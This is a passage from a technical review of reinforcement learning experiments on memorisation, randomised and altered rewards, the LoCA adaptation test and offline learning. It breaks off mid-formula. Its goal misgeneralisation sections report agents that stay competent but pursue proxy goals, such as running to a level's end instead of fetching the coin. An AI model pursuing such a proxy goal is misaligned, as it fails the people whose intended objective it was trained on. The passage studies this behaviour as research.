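With 100 seeds and *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 0.5, the agent receives on average about half the true reward in every bin, which is a weaker signal but still rewards the same behaviour. At *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1, only small accidental differences in reward remain. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau describe this pattern, but an agent would produce it even without reaching a limit on what it can store.

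Whether an agent can tell the seeds apart depends on the task. In Cartpole, it observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, none of which identifies the seed. Two episodes that start differently can soon reach almost the same state with different multipliers. In Reacher, the observation includes the target's coordinates, which stay fixed throughout the episode, so the agent could in principle use them to look up the right multipliers.

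The single-seed result has a different weakness. The agent has only three multipliers to learn, one per bin, and each applies across a wide band of states. It can learn a general rule, such as "leaning to the right gives the highest reward", without storing anything about particular situations. The random-label experiment, by contrast, gave each of 50,000 images its own arbitrary label. To require a comparable amount of memorising, the control tasks would need far more bins, or many seeds that the agent can recognise.

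### The Cartpole problem

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the Cartpole result to the reward of 1 at every step, which leaves the agent enough positive reward to learn the task even after randomisation. More generally, the agent can learn to balance the pole from any reward that makes it worth prolonging the episode, so a good score does not show that it learned from the true reward.

According to *Cart Pole*, the task's documentation in the widely used Gymnasium library, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart leaves the track, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version). If the three bins divide the permitted angles equally, the pole is either leaning left (−12° to −4°), upright (−4° to 4°) or leaning right (4° to 12°). Every episode starts with the pole within about 3° of vertical, in the upright bin. At *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1, each bin is equally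 likely to have a positive or a negative multiplier.

If the upright bin has a positive multiplier, an agent gets more total reward by balancing the pole for longer. With a multiplier of 0.1, an agent that drops the pole after 10 steps gets about 1, and an agent that keeps it upright for 200 steps gets 20. The second agent would get 200 on the original task.

If the upright bin is negative and a leaning bin is positive, the agent can still gain reward by keeping the pole up. For example, if upright gives −0.2 and leaning right gives +0.6, its total reward is positive when it spends more than a quarter of its time in the right-hand bin and the rest upright. It can't hold the pole at a steady lean indefinitely, because the cart has to keep accelerating underneath it and the track is short. To keep collecting reward, it has to control the pole, and the original reward gives +1 for each step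 it does so, whatever the angle.

If all three multipliers are negative, every step costs something, and the agent does best to let the pole drop at once. This is the only combination that always favours failure. The chance of avoiding it, again calculated here for illustration, is

$$
P(\text{at least one positive multiplier}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{8}.
$$

The substitute reward will favour long episodes somewhat less often than that, because a small positive multiplier in a leaning bin may not make up for a large negative one in the upright bin. The chance that the upright bin itself is positive is 1/2. At lower values of *p*<sub>rand</sub>, both chances are higher:

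| *p*<sub>rand</sub> | Upright bin positive | At least one bin positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.5% |

Training on more seeds does not solve the problem. An agent that cannot tell the seeds apart responds to the average multiplier in each bin, and at *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1 that average is also equally likely to be positive or negative. The average is usually small, which slows learning, but its sign still determines whether the agent is rewarded for staying up.

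The outcome also depends on how the programmer writes the reward. Gymnasium offers an optional version of Cartpole in which every step earns 0 except the one that ends the episode in failure, which earns −1. An agent that maximises this reward also learns to keep the pole up. With this version, however, a negative multiplier turns the penalty for failing into a positive reward. At *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1 there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of the three bins rewards the agent for failing there, either by dropping the pole to one side or by driving off the track with the pole upright. Agents would then often do badly on the original task, even though their ability to memorise would be unchanged.

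In Gymnasium's standard *Acrobot*, each step before the goal earns −1, so a negative multiplier rewards the agent for delaying. The pendulum starts hanging straight down. If the bin for that position has a negative multiplier, the agent can collect reward by leaving the pendulum there.

Gymnasium's *Reacher* is the better test. Its episodes always last 50 steps, so the agent cannot gain by making them longer or shorter. The true reward penalises distance from the target, and a negative multiplier turns that penalty into a reward for staying away. An agent that learns this substitute reward behaves visibly differently from one that learns the true reward.

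### Failed optimisation and limited capacity

A lack of capacity is as doubtful an explanation here as it was in the mazes. The 100 seeds have 300 multipliers in total, which take up 2,400 bits even at eight bits each. The networks for the tasks with short lists of numbers had about a quarter of a million weights. Song and Ye measured storage of about 0.78 bits per parameter when they fitted random labels with small transformers, the kind of network used in language models. At that rate, these control networks could hold more than 80 times what the multipliers require.

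Song and Ye point out that their storage figures are the most that training achieved on the dataset sizes they tried, not an upper bound for the architecture. A network may fail to fit random data because no setting of its weights fits the data, or because training did not find one that does.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) separated these two causes for Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN. They used eight tasks small enough to calculate the exact value of every action in every state. They fitted networks directly to these values to measure how closely each network could represent them. They then trained the same kind of network by Q-learning, using exact information about all states and actions to rule out sampling error. In small networks, Q-learning often found a solution far from the best one the network could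 represent.

Q-learning is prone to this because it learns from its own estimates. The target for one state is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state (*bootstrapping*), so an error in one estimate spreads to others. Fu and colleagues found that large networks reduced the problem. This makes the MNIST result ambiguous too. A larger network may have memorised the random labels because it had more capacity or because it was easier to train.

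Training can also change how readily a network learns something new. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, define a network's *target-fitting capacity* by the error that remains after it has tried to fit a random function *f*:

$$
C(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big]\Big], \qquad \theta' = \mathcal{O}(\theta_0, P_X, f).
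$$

Here 𝒩 is the network with its current weights θ₀, 𝒟 describes the inputs *x* and the random functions, and *g* is the network's output. The optimiser 𝒪 has a fixed training budget and produces the new weights θ′. A smaller *C* means a better fit. The definition includes the optimiser and the starting weights, so two networks of the same size can have different capacities, and one network's capacity can change as it trains.

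Lyle and colleagues showed that training a network on a succession of targets can reduce its ability to fit new ones. They trained networks on 30 random target functions in succession, using 1,000 MNIST images and the same training budget for each function. The networks fitted later functions less well, and the smaller ones deteriorated most. In larger networks, with about a million weights, earlier training helped instead. The researchers then saved copies of three kinds of Atari agent at different stages of training and gave each copy 50,000 steps to fit the outputs of a random network. In most games, copies from later in training did modestly worse.

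An agent that has to learn random multipliers is in a similar position. Its value estimates and the targets it has to fit change throughout training. By the time it reaches an unfamiliar part of the state space, its network may have become harder to train, which recent work calls *plasticity loss*. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists optimisation problems and a reduced ability to represent the data among the proposed causes, and treats diverging value estimates as one mechanism that can cause severe plasticity loss.

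Even outside reinforcement learning, a network may fail to memorise examples because it is learning slowly. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) points out that training examples update the same weights and may compete for storage, so learning one can slow the learning of others. An experimenter who stops training after a fixed time could mistake this slowdown for a network that has run out of capacity.

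To separate these explanations, one could train the same network with supervised learning to predict the altered reward from the state and the seed. If the network succeeded but the agent did not, the network had enough capacity to memorise the multipliers, and the cause would lie in how the agent learns or explores. If the network succeeded only when its input included the seed, the agent's observations lacked information needed to predict the reward.

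### Scores and repeated runs

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau warn that their reward values are not comparable between settings of *p*<sub>rand</sub>, because the multipliers change the return of even a random policy. If a policy's states were spread evenly over the bins, a return of −100 under the true reward would average about −50 under the altered reward at *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 0.5, and about 0 at *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1. The policy would appear to improve as *p*<sub>rand</sub> rose, even though it had not changed. Running a random policy under the same multipliers would give a baseline for each setting.

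Zhang, Ballas and Pineau averaged each curve over five runs, which was common in 2018 but is few for such unstable algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five, can produce average curves that look as if they came from different algorithms. Their ordinary-reward results are also uneven. Reacher agents with two training seeds scored −27.2, far below the −11.3 of agents with one. An extra starting condition should not make the task that much harder, so a failed run is a more likely explanation.

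The random multipliers add a source of variation that an ordinary comparison does not have. Suppose that five one-seed Cartpole runs at *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1 each have their own multipliers. The chance that no run draws three negative multipliers is (7/8)⁵, or 51%. Otherwise, at least one agent does best by dropping the pole quickly, because all its rewards are negative, and this could lower the five-run average by almost 40 points on the 200-step version. If all five runs share one set of multipliers, their average reflects only that one draw, however many times the researchers repeat the training.

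The method in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) would help to plan a better experiment. It divides the variation in an agent's score between the training run, the test maps and the randomness of the evaluation episodes. More runs, maps or evaluations reduce the uncertainty from each source respectively. For the multiplier test, the experimenter would have to add the draw of the multipliers as a separate source and repeat that draw many times.

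### Later use of the test

Researchers have adopted separate training and test seeds more readily than random multipliers. Cobbe and colleagues mention randomised rewards in one sentence of their CoinRun paper, as a way to measure undesirable memorisation, but do not use them. The random target functions of Lyle and colleagues resemble the multiplier test more closely, and have the advantage that the experimenter can check directly how well the network has fitted them.

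Pineau used the image game again two years later, without random rewards. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) builds the game from CIFAR10 and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The agent starts with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of the image. At each step it either moves the window or names one of ten classes, and the episode ends after a correct answer or 20 steps.

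A wrong answer does not end the episode in this version, so an agent could often reach the right answer without memorising the random labels. An agent that guessed a class at random at every step would find the right one within 20 steps in about 88% of episodes, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. The experimenter would have to look at the first answer, or at the number of steps, to tell whether the agent had memorised the labels.

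Bengio and colleagues studied how learning about one example affects another by measuring *interference*, the degree to which the updates for two examples push the network's weights in the same direction. Low interference accompanied a small generalisation gap in image classifiers but, given enough training data, tended to accompany a large gap in agents that learn values by bootstrapping. On Atari games, an update to one state improved the estimates for neighbouring states by less than a tenth as much as in comparable supervised training. The researchers hypothesise that bootstrapping pushes agents towards memorising. Agents that learned a policy directly, without value estimates, mostly showed no strong relation between interference and the gap.

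The Cartpole and Acrobot agents used Double DQN, which learns values by bootstrapping, while the Reacher and Thrower agents used PPO, which trains a policy directly with the help of a value estimate. A difference between the two pairs of tasks could therefore come from the learning algorithm as well as from the reward. An experimenter would have to run both kinds of algorithm on the same task with the same multipliers to separate the two effects.

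## Moving or changing the reward after training

The maze and control experiments used random rewards during training. An experimenter can instead train an agent on the true reward and change the reward afterwards. Unlike training on fixed random rewards, this gives the agent no arbitrary facts to memorise, so it can show what the agent learned from the ordinary task. Some experimenters freeze the policy after training and observe its behaviour, while others let the agent keep learning under the new reward.

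### What a frozen policy can respond to

A new reward can change a frozen policy's behaviour only by changing what the agent observes. Suppose that in the grid game the red ball becomes worth −1 and the blue ball +1 after training, but both look the same as before. An agent that has learned the game perfectly still goes to the red ball, so its return falls from +1 to −1, as does the return of an agent that memorised a route to the red ball in every level.

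More generally, let *r* be the old reward and *r*′ the new one. If the observations do not depend on the reward and the episodes end as before, a frozen policy π produces the same episodes τ under both, and its return changes by

$$
R_{r'}(\pi) - R_{r}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(r'_t - r_t)\right].
$$

If an agent cannot detect that the reward has changed, it behaves as before, and any change in its score comes only from scoring the same behaviour differently. A failure is therefore informative only if the agent could find out about the change. It could do so by seeing the reward-giving object move, by receiving its latest reward as an input, or by continuing to train under the new reward.

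*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) reports a related maze experiment in which the experimenters closed a gate on the agent's usual route instead of changing the reward. A frozen agent kept heading for the gate and failed. An agent that could revise its route recovered, but only after the closed gate came into view, and it recovered sooner when it could see further.

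### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the platform game mentioned earlier, Cobbe and colleagues made the coin the only source of reward and always placed it at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that has learned to get the coin earns the same return on every level as one that has learned to run to the right-hand end, so an ordinary test on new levels cannot show which of the two an agent has learned.

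Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by moving the coin. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. They then froze the policy and placed the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

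An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it misses means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and reports both. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a scripted policy that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. It ran past the coin in at most about 41% of levels, since it may have died in some of the levels where it missed. Langosco and colleagues instead used the rate at which an agent would pick up an invisible coin as their baseline, and their agents also did slightly better than that.

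The agents could learn about the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed far fewer coins in testing, and randomising more levels reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the original failure, varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way also collected coins placed anywhere else in the level.

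### How many unusual levels it takes

The 2% figure does not carry over to other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent can ignore rare levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so its average shortfall is

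$$
V(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) \;\le\; \alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 \;=\; \alpha.
$$

If α is 1%, the agent can be within 0.01 of the best possible average and still have the wrong goal. Training that stops this close to the optimum may never correct the goal.

In one set of experiments, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. The researchers varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. When they drew levels at random in these proportions, the agents kept favouring the corner until the share reached about 10%. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough for agents to learn to go to the cheese rather than the dish.

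The researchers lowered these thresholds by giving the agent more practice on levels where its return fell furthest short of the best possible return. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when the cheese lay elsewhere in 1% of the levels. The strongest version, which also created new levels by editing old ones, worked at every non-zero share they tried. However, these results relied on the exact best return for each level, which the researchers calculated by solving the maze. In a harder game, the method did worse than drawing levels at random when they estimated the best return from the agent's past scores.

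### Other goals that came apart

Langosco and colleagues made similar changes to three other games:

| Game | In training | In testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
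| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the cheese maze, the researchers also varied the cheese's position within a region in the corner during training. As the region grew, the agent performed better when the cheese was placed fully at random, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In Keys and Chests, collecting every key made sense during training, when keys were scarce. In testing, the agent could use only half of the keys, and detours to collect the rest delayed its reward.

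The maze with a line is a different kind of test because nothing in the agent's training made either colour or shape the correct feature to follow. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, following colour rather than shape. This shows which feature it had picked up, but it counts as an error only if the experimenter specifies in advance that lines are what matter.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences much more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes, generating a new maze for every episode. Twelve agents had one goal object throughout. The other 96 trained in two stages of 3 million steps each, usually with a different object in the second stage. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276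 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

The agents' preferences were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score every object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem, so a preference seen in one pair of objects is not enough to establish a general rule about such networks.

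Agents still favoured features of the first rewarded object after the second stage rewarded a different one, even when the second object lacked those features. When both objects were red, for example, agents learned to value the second object's shape much less than when the colours differed. The order of the two stages could also change the final preferences considerably. An experimenter who changes the reward and then tests a frozen policy is therefore partly measuring what the policy learned before the change.

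### Wrong goals and memorised levels

Langosco and colleagues use *goal misgeneralisation* for the case in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the true reward. The CoinRun agent is an example. It had not simply memorised its training levels, because it could still get past the hazards of levels it had never played. Two tests on new levels would separate the possibilities:

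| What the agent has learned | New level, coin at the end | New level, coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to its training levels | Dies or gets stuck | Dies or gets stuck |
| To run to the right-hand end | Gets the coin | Reaches the end, and gets the coin only by accident |
| To get the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |

Moving the coin in a *training* level would be less useful, because an agent that had memorised the level and an agent that had learned to run to the right would both miss it. The experimenter needs both an unfamiliar level, to test competence, and a moved coin, to test which goal the agent learned.

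Even a competent agent's goal can be hard to identify from its behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been running to the right or looking for the wall where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between the two. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Its critic, however, gave its highest value estimates just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. This is another case in which an agent's actor and critic had learned different information about a level.

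The researchers also tried to define the difference between pursuing a wrong goal and failing to act competently. They calculated how probable a path through a grid would be if the agent were heading for some particular square, and if it followed a fixed rule that depended only on what lay directly ahead. They tested the calculation on paths they had generated by rule. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when the paths led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when they wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and it depends on which goals and rules the experimenter includes.

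The distinction between learning a wrong goal and memorising is less clear in a single maze than in CoinRun. An agent that always walks to the reward's old location has a wrong goal, but it has also memorised a fact about that maze. To find out how much it has memorised, the experimenter has to vary the starting point and the map as well as the reward's location.

### Fixed and random goals in navigation

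Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, varied all three. Their agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional maze and 1,200 steps to reach a goal worth +10 as often as possible. Each time it reached the goal, it restarted from the same point or a different one, while the goal stayed in place until the episode ended. Small rewards for apples encouraged it to explore.

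The agent's network had a memory and took the current image, previous reward and previous action as inputs. The agent could therefore find a goal in an unknown position, remember where it was and return to it. In this way it could adapt within an episode without any change to the network's weights.

To find out whether the agent did this, the researchers compared the time it took to find the goal at first with the average time it took to return. If it reached the goal *N* times, at steps τ₁ to τ_*N*, the ratio is

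$$
\text{Latency} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N - \tau_1}.
$$

An agent that first finds the goal at step 300 and returns at steps 400, 500 and 600 takes 100 steps per return, so its ratio is 300 / 100 = 3. A ratio near 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again faster, unless it already knew the position from training. The researchers also divided the distance the agent travelled on its return trips by the approximate shortest distance, so 1 is ideal.

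| Goal | Start | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Paths close to the shortest |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Paths close to the shortest |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Returned faster on average, but not by the shortest path |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Returned faster on average, but not by the shortest path |
| Random | Random | Random, from 1,000 | No faster on return, with long detours |

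With a fixed goal and map, the agent could store the best move for each place in the maze and did not need to remember anything during the episode. It found short paths even from random starting points, so it had stored more than one route. The researchers did not train an agent with a fixed goal and then move the goal, which would have shown directly whether the agent kept going to the old place.

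The researchers tested the agents in the last row on ten of their 1,000 training maps. The agents thus failed to use map information even in mazes they had met before, although this result could easily be mistaken for memorisation. On 100 new maps, they also showed no measurable ability to use what they had found. Reward on these new maps rose when the number of training maps went from 10 to 100 and then levelled off. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned an average way of exploring, which needs little knowledge of any particular map.

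Results from two very simple mazes, each with only two paths to the goal, supported this. An agent trained on 1,000 maps took the shorter path 50.4% of the time in one maze and 42.6% in the other. Neither figure is better than choosing at random, though the spread in the second maze was large (±35.1 percentage points).

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) told the agent which object to find, so it did not need to discover the goal. They based their test on rat experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they found in a maze, but when they were later hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place.

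In each of the researchers' mazes, the agent was trained to find 15 of 20 objects and often passed the other five, which were never its targets there. It reached the 15 familiar targets far more reliably than the other five, even from new starting points. Giving it records of relevant earlier episodes substantially improved its results on those five, but they remained well below its results on the familiar targets. The agent had evidently learned more than fixed routes, but what it learned about a maze was closely tied to the goals that had earned it rewards.

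### The LoCA test

Almost any agent that keeps learning after the reward changes will adapt if it gets enough new experience throughout the environment. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test restricts that experience to a small region. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues designed the test in *The LoCA Regret* (2020) to distinguish *model-based* agents, which learn to predict the next state and reward and plan with those predictions, from *model-free* agents, which learn action values or a policy directly.

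The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside this zone cannot leave it before the episode ends. The original test has three phases:

1. The agent trains throughout the environment, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
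3. The agent trains throughout the environment again, with rewards of 1 at T1 and 2 at T2.

Only one reward has changed, yet the best action is now different almost everywhere. In the first phase, an agent that is *d*₁ steps from T1 and *d*₂ from T2 should go to T1 if 4γ^*d*₁ is more than 2γ^*d*₂, or in other words if

$$
d_1 - d_2 < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.
$$

With the researchers' γ of 0.97, the right-hand side is about 22.8, so T1 is the better destination even if it is up to 22 steps farther away than T2. After the change, T2 is better by the same margin. On their 25-by-4 grid, this switches the best destination from most squares.

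An agent that plans well can work this out from the second phase alone, because it already knows the way to T2 and what T2 is worth. To measure this, the researchers paused training at intervals in the third phase and started the agent about halfway between the two end points. If *f*ᵢ is the fraction of these episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations, its score is

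$$
\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.
$$

If there is an evaluation every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.4 and then 1 at every later evaluation, the regret is 1,000 + 600 = 1,600. An agent that goes to T2 from the start has a regret of 0.

The moved coin, the navigation task and LoCA differ both in how the agent can learn of the change and in what a failure means:

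| Test | What changes | How the agent can find out | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved coin | The coin's place, after training | It sees the coin | If it still plays well, it is following another cue |
| Navigation with random goals | The goal's place, in every episode | It reaches the goal and receives the reward as an input | It doesn't make good use of what it found earlier in the episode |
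| LoCA | The reward at one end point, once | It trains on the new reward near that point | The new reward doesn't properly change its choices elsewhere |

LoCA uses only one environment, so failing it is not evidence that an agent has memorised levels. Even an agent with an excellent general policy for the old reward will fail if it cannot apply what it learns about the new reward to places it has not revisited.

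### Results with the original score

Van Seijen and colleagues used the grid to compare simple agents that keep a table with an entry for each state. They also measured regret without the first two phases to see how fast each agent learned the task from scratch.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, full planning at every step | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same with a learning rate ten times smaller | 78,790 | 0 |
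| Model-based, updates only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(0.95), model-free | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, model-free | 68,250 | 39,520 |

The agent with the small learning rate was the slowest of the five to learn from scratch but adapted at once, so LoCA regret does not simply measure speed of learning. Having a model did not guarantee low regret. An agent whose model predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, while one whose model predicted five steps ahead had a regret of 34,770. Predictions over several steps depend on what the agent does in between, and the five-step model had learned its predictions while the agent was heading for T1.

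The researchers then tested MuZero, a model-based agent that had set records on Atari games, on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. With its best settings for this test, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). When both agents were trained from scratch, the same version of MuZero had the higher regret, at 15,210 against 12,550. So MuZero had gained something from the first two phases, but it still needed further training to do what a good planner would have done immediately. Another model-based agent, PlaNet, never learned the task, so the researchers could not give it a score.

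### The revised test and its verdicts

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found several problems with this score. It depends on the time limit and on where the evaluation episodes start, and in an environment with random events even a perfect agent can end up at T1 by chance. Once an agent trains everywhere again in the third phase, it can also recover quickly for reasons unrelated to planning, such as better exploration.

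In every phase, their version compares the average return from starting points throughout the environment with the best possible return. An agent is *adaptive* if it comes close to the best return in both of the first two phases, and *non-adaptive* if it does so only in the first. If it fails in the first phase, it gets neither label. The third phase is now optional, but it can show whether an agent is able to learn the new task at all.

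Wan and colleagues first tried three tabular model-based agents that learned the original task equally well. Only one adapted, and it used a one-step model to update the values of randomly selected states. An agent that updated only its current state failed because it never left the zone around T1 in the second phase. An agent with a two-step model also failed, for the reason already seen in the original test. These two agents mostly moved back and forth and got no reward, so their returns were lower than those of the model-free Sarsa(λ), which also failed to adapt but kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1. A higher return in the second phase therefore indicates better adaptation only if it approaches the optimum.

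The researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a neural-network model of the environment from images. The task was a version of Reacher with two targets for the arm. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt, whether the researchers kept or cleared the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the model learns. When they kept it, the buffer still contained the reward of 4 at T1, and DreamerV2 overestimated the new reward. When they cleared it as the reward changed, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

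The replay buffer can fail either by keeping outdated experience or by losing experience that is still valid. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) largely solved both problems by removing the oldest experience only from the neighbourhood of each new observation. The agent thus replaced its records of T1 and kept those of T2. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted with this buffer. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, while the version with a large ordinary buffer predicted about 2.5.

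Whether an agent is judged adaptive can also depend on when the experimenter measures its performance. In a small grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in the second phase, and an experimenter who stopped at that peak would have called them adaptive. Their performance then got worse as new experience replaced what they had stored about the rest of the grid.

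Passing LoCA shows only a narrow ability, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe the test as an analytical tool rather than a benchmark. Exploration was easy in their tasks, and the arm needed only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that the original tasks have deterministic rewards and fixed dynamics, and proposes harder versions with random rewards and changing dynamics. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that LoCA resets the environment after each episode, so it doesn't test agents that must learn without interruption.

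Old experience still hinders newer agents, although the recent experiments change the physics rather than the reward. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), DreamerV3 controlled a simulated walking figure when the experimenters either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the figure's motors. An agent that kept its full buffer never recovered from either change. One that discarded old experience when the change happened recovered quickly, and after the motor change it finished up to 294 points ahead, averaged over three runs. However, the experimenters told this agent when the change happened.

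Discarding experience without such a signal is risky. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a full buffer with one that kept only the latest 10,000 steps, or about twenty episodes, on the same kind of task. The short buffer helped after permanent changes but hurt when the old conditions kept returning. When nothing changed, the agent scored 735 with the short buffer and 936 with the full one.

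## Wrong rewards when learning from a fixed dataset

The agents in the LoCA experiments kept adding to their stored experience by acting. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and cannot try out actions itself. The dataset consists of *transitions*, each with a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

Unlike in the mazes, the agent's experience therefore does not depend on its reward. An experimenter can replace the reward in every transition, leave the states and actions unchanged, train an agent on the altered data, and score it on the true task.

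Two research groups found that offline agents often did well on the true task after training on rewards that were zero, constant, random or reversed. The maze agents showed that they had memorised something by earning the random rewards, but the offline agents did well on a reward they had never received, so their results need a different interpretation.

### Cloning and pessimism

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which ignores the rewards and trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. A cloned policy usually performs about as well as the behaviour it copies. Offline reinforcement learning is designed to outperform that behaviour by using the rewards to pick out the better actions and join good stretches of different recordings. This requires estimating the value of each action, including actions that rarely or never appear in the data.

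Those estimates are risky. An agent that overrates an action while acting for itself will try the action and find out. An offline agent never finds out until someone deploys it. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, algorithms for agents that act often inflate the value of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration, while offline algorithms do the reverse and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. This is *pessimism*. In one standard method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the estimated value of action *a* in state *s* at step *h* is

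$$
Q_h(s,a) = \bar{r} + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big] - b,
$$

where the first term is the estimated reward, the second is the expected value of the next state *s*′, and *b* is the penalty, which grows as the data on that action become sparser.

A choice between two slot machines shows why pessimism helps. Suppose the data contain 1,000 plays of machine A, with an average payout of 0.7, and a single play of machine B, which paid 1. A learner that trusts the averages picks B. A pessimistic learner that subtracts a penalty of 1 divided by the square root of the number of plays values A at about 0.67 and B at 0, so it picks A. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a problem of this kind to show that a pessimistic learner can match any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the alternatives badly. Without pessimism, the data must cover every option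 well enough to rule out a fluke.

Other algorithms apply the same caution differently, for example by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. All of them bias the agent towards familiar behaviour, independently of the reward.

### Testing a benchmark with uninformative rewards

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) developed a method that shows people pairs of short recordings, asks which they prefer, and fits a reward function to the answers. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on the fitted reward. The researchers studied wrong rewards because they wanted to judge the fitted reward by the policy's score, so they needed tasks where a bad reward leads to a bad policy.

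They looked for such tasks in D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, mazes and traffic control. They trained agents with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. The column headed "random" in their table almost certainly shows the score of a policy that acts at random, rather than of agents trained on random rewards, because the score is the same for all five datasets of one robot and for all four algorithms.

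To measure how much the true reward contributed, they calculated a degradation percentage:

$$
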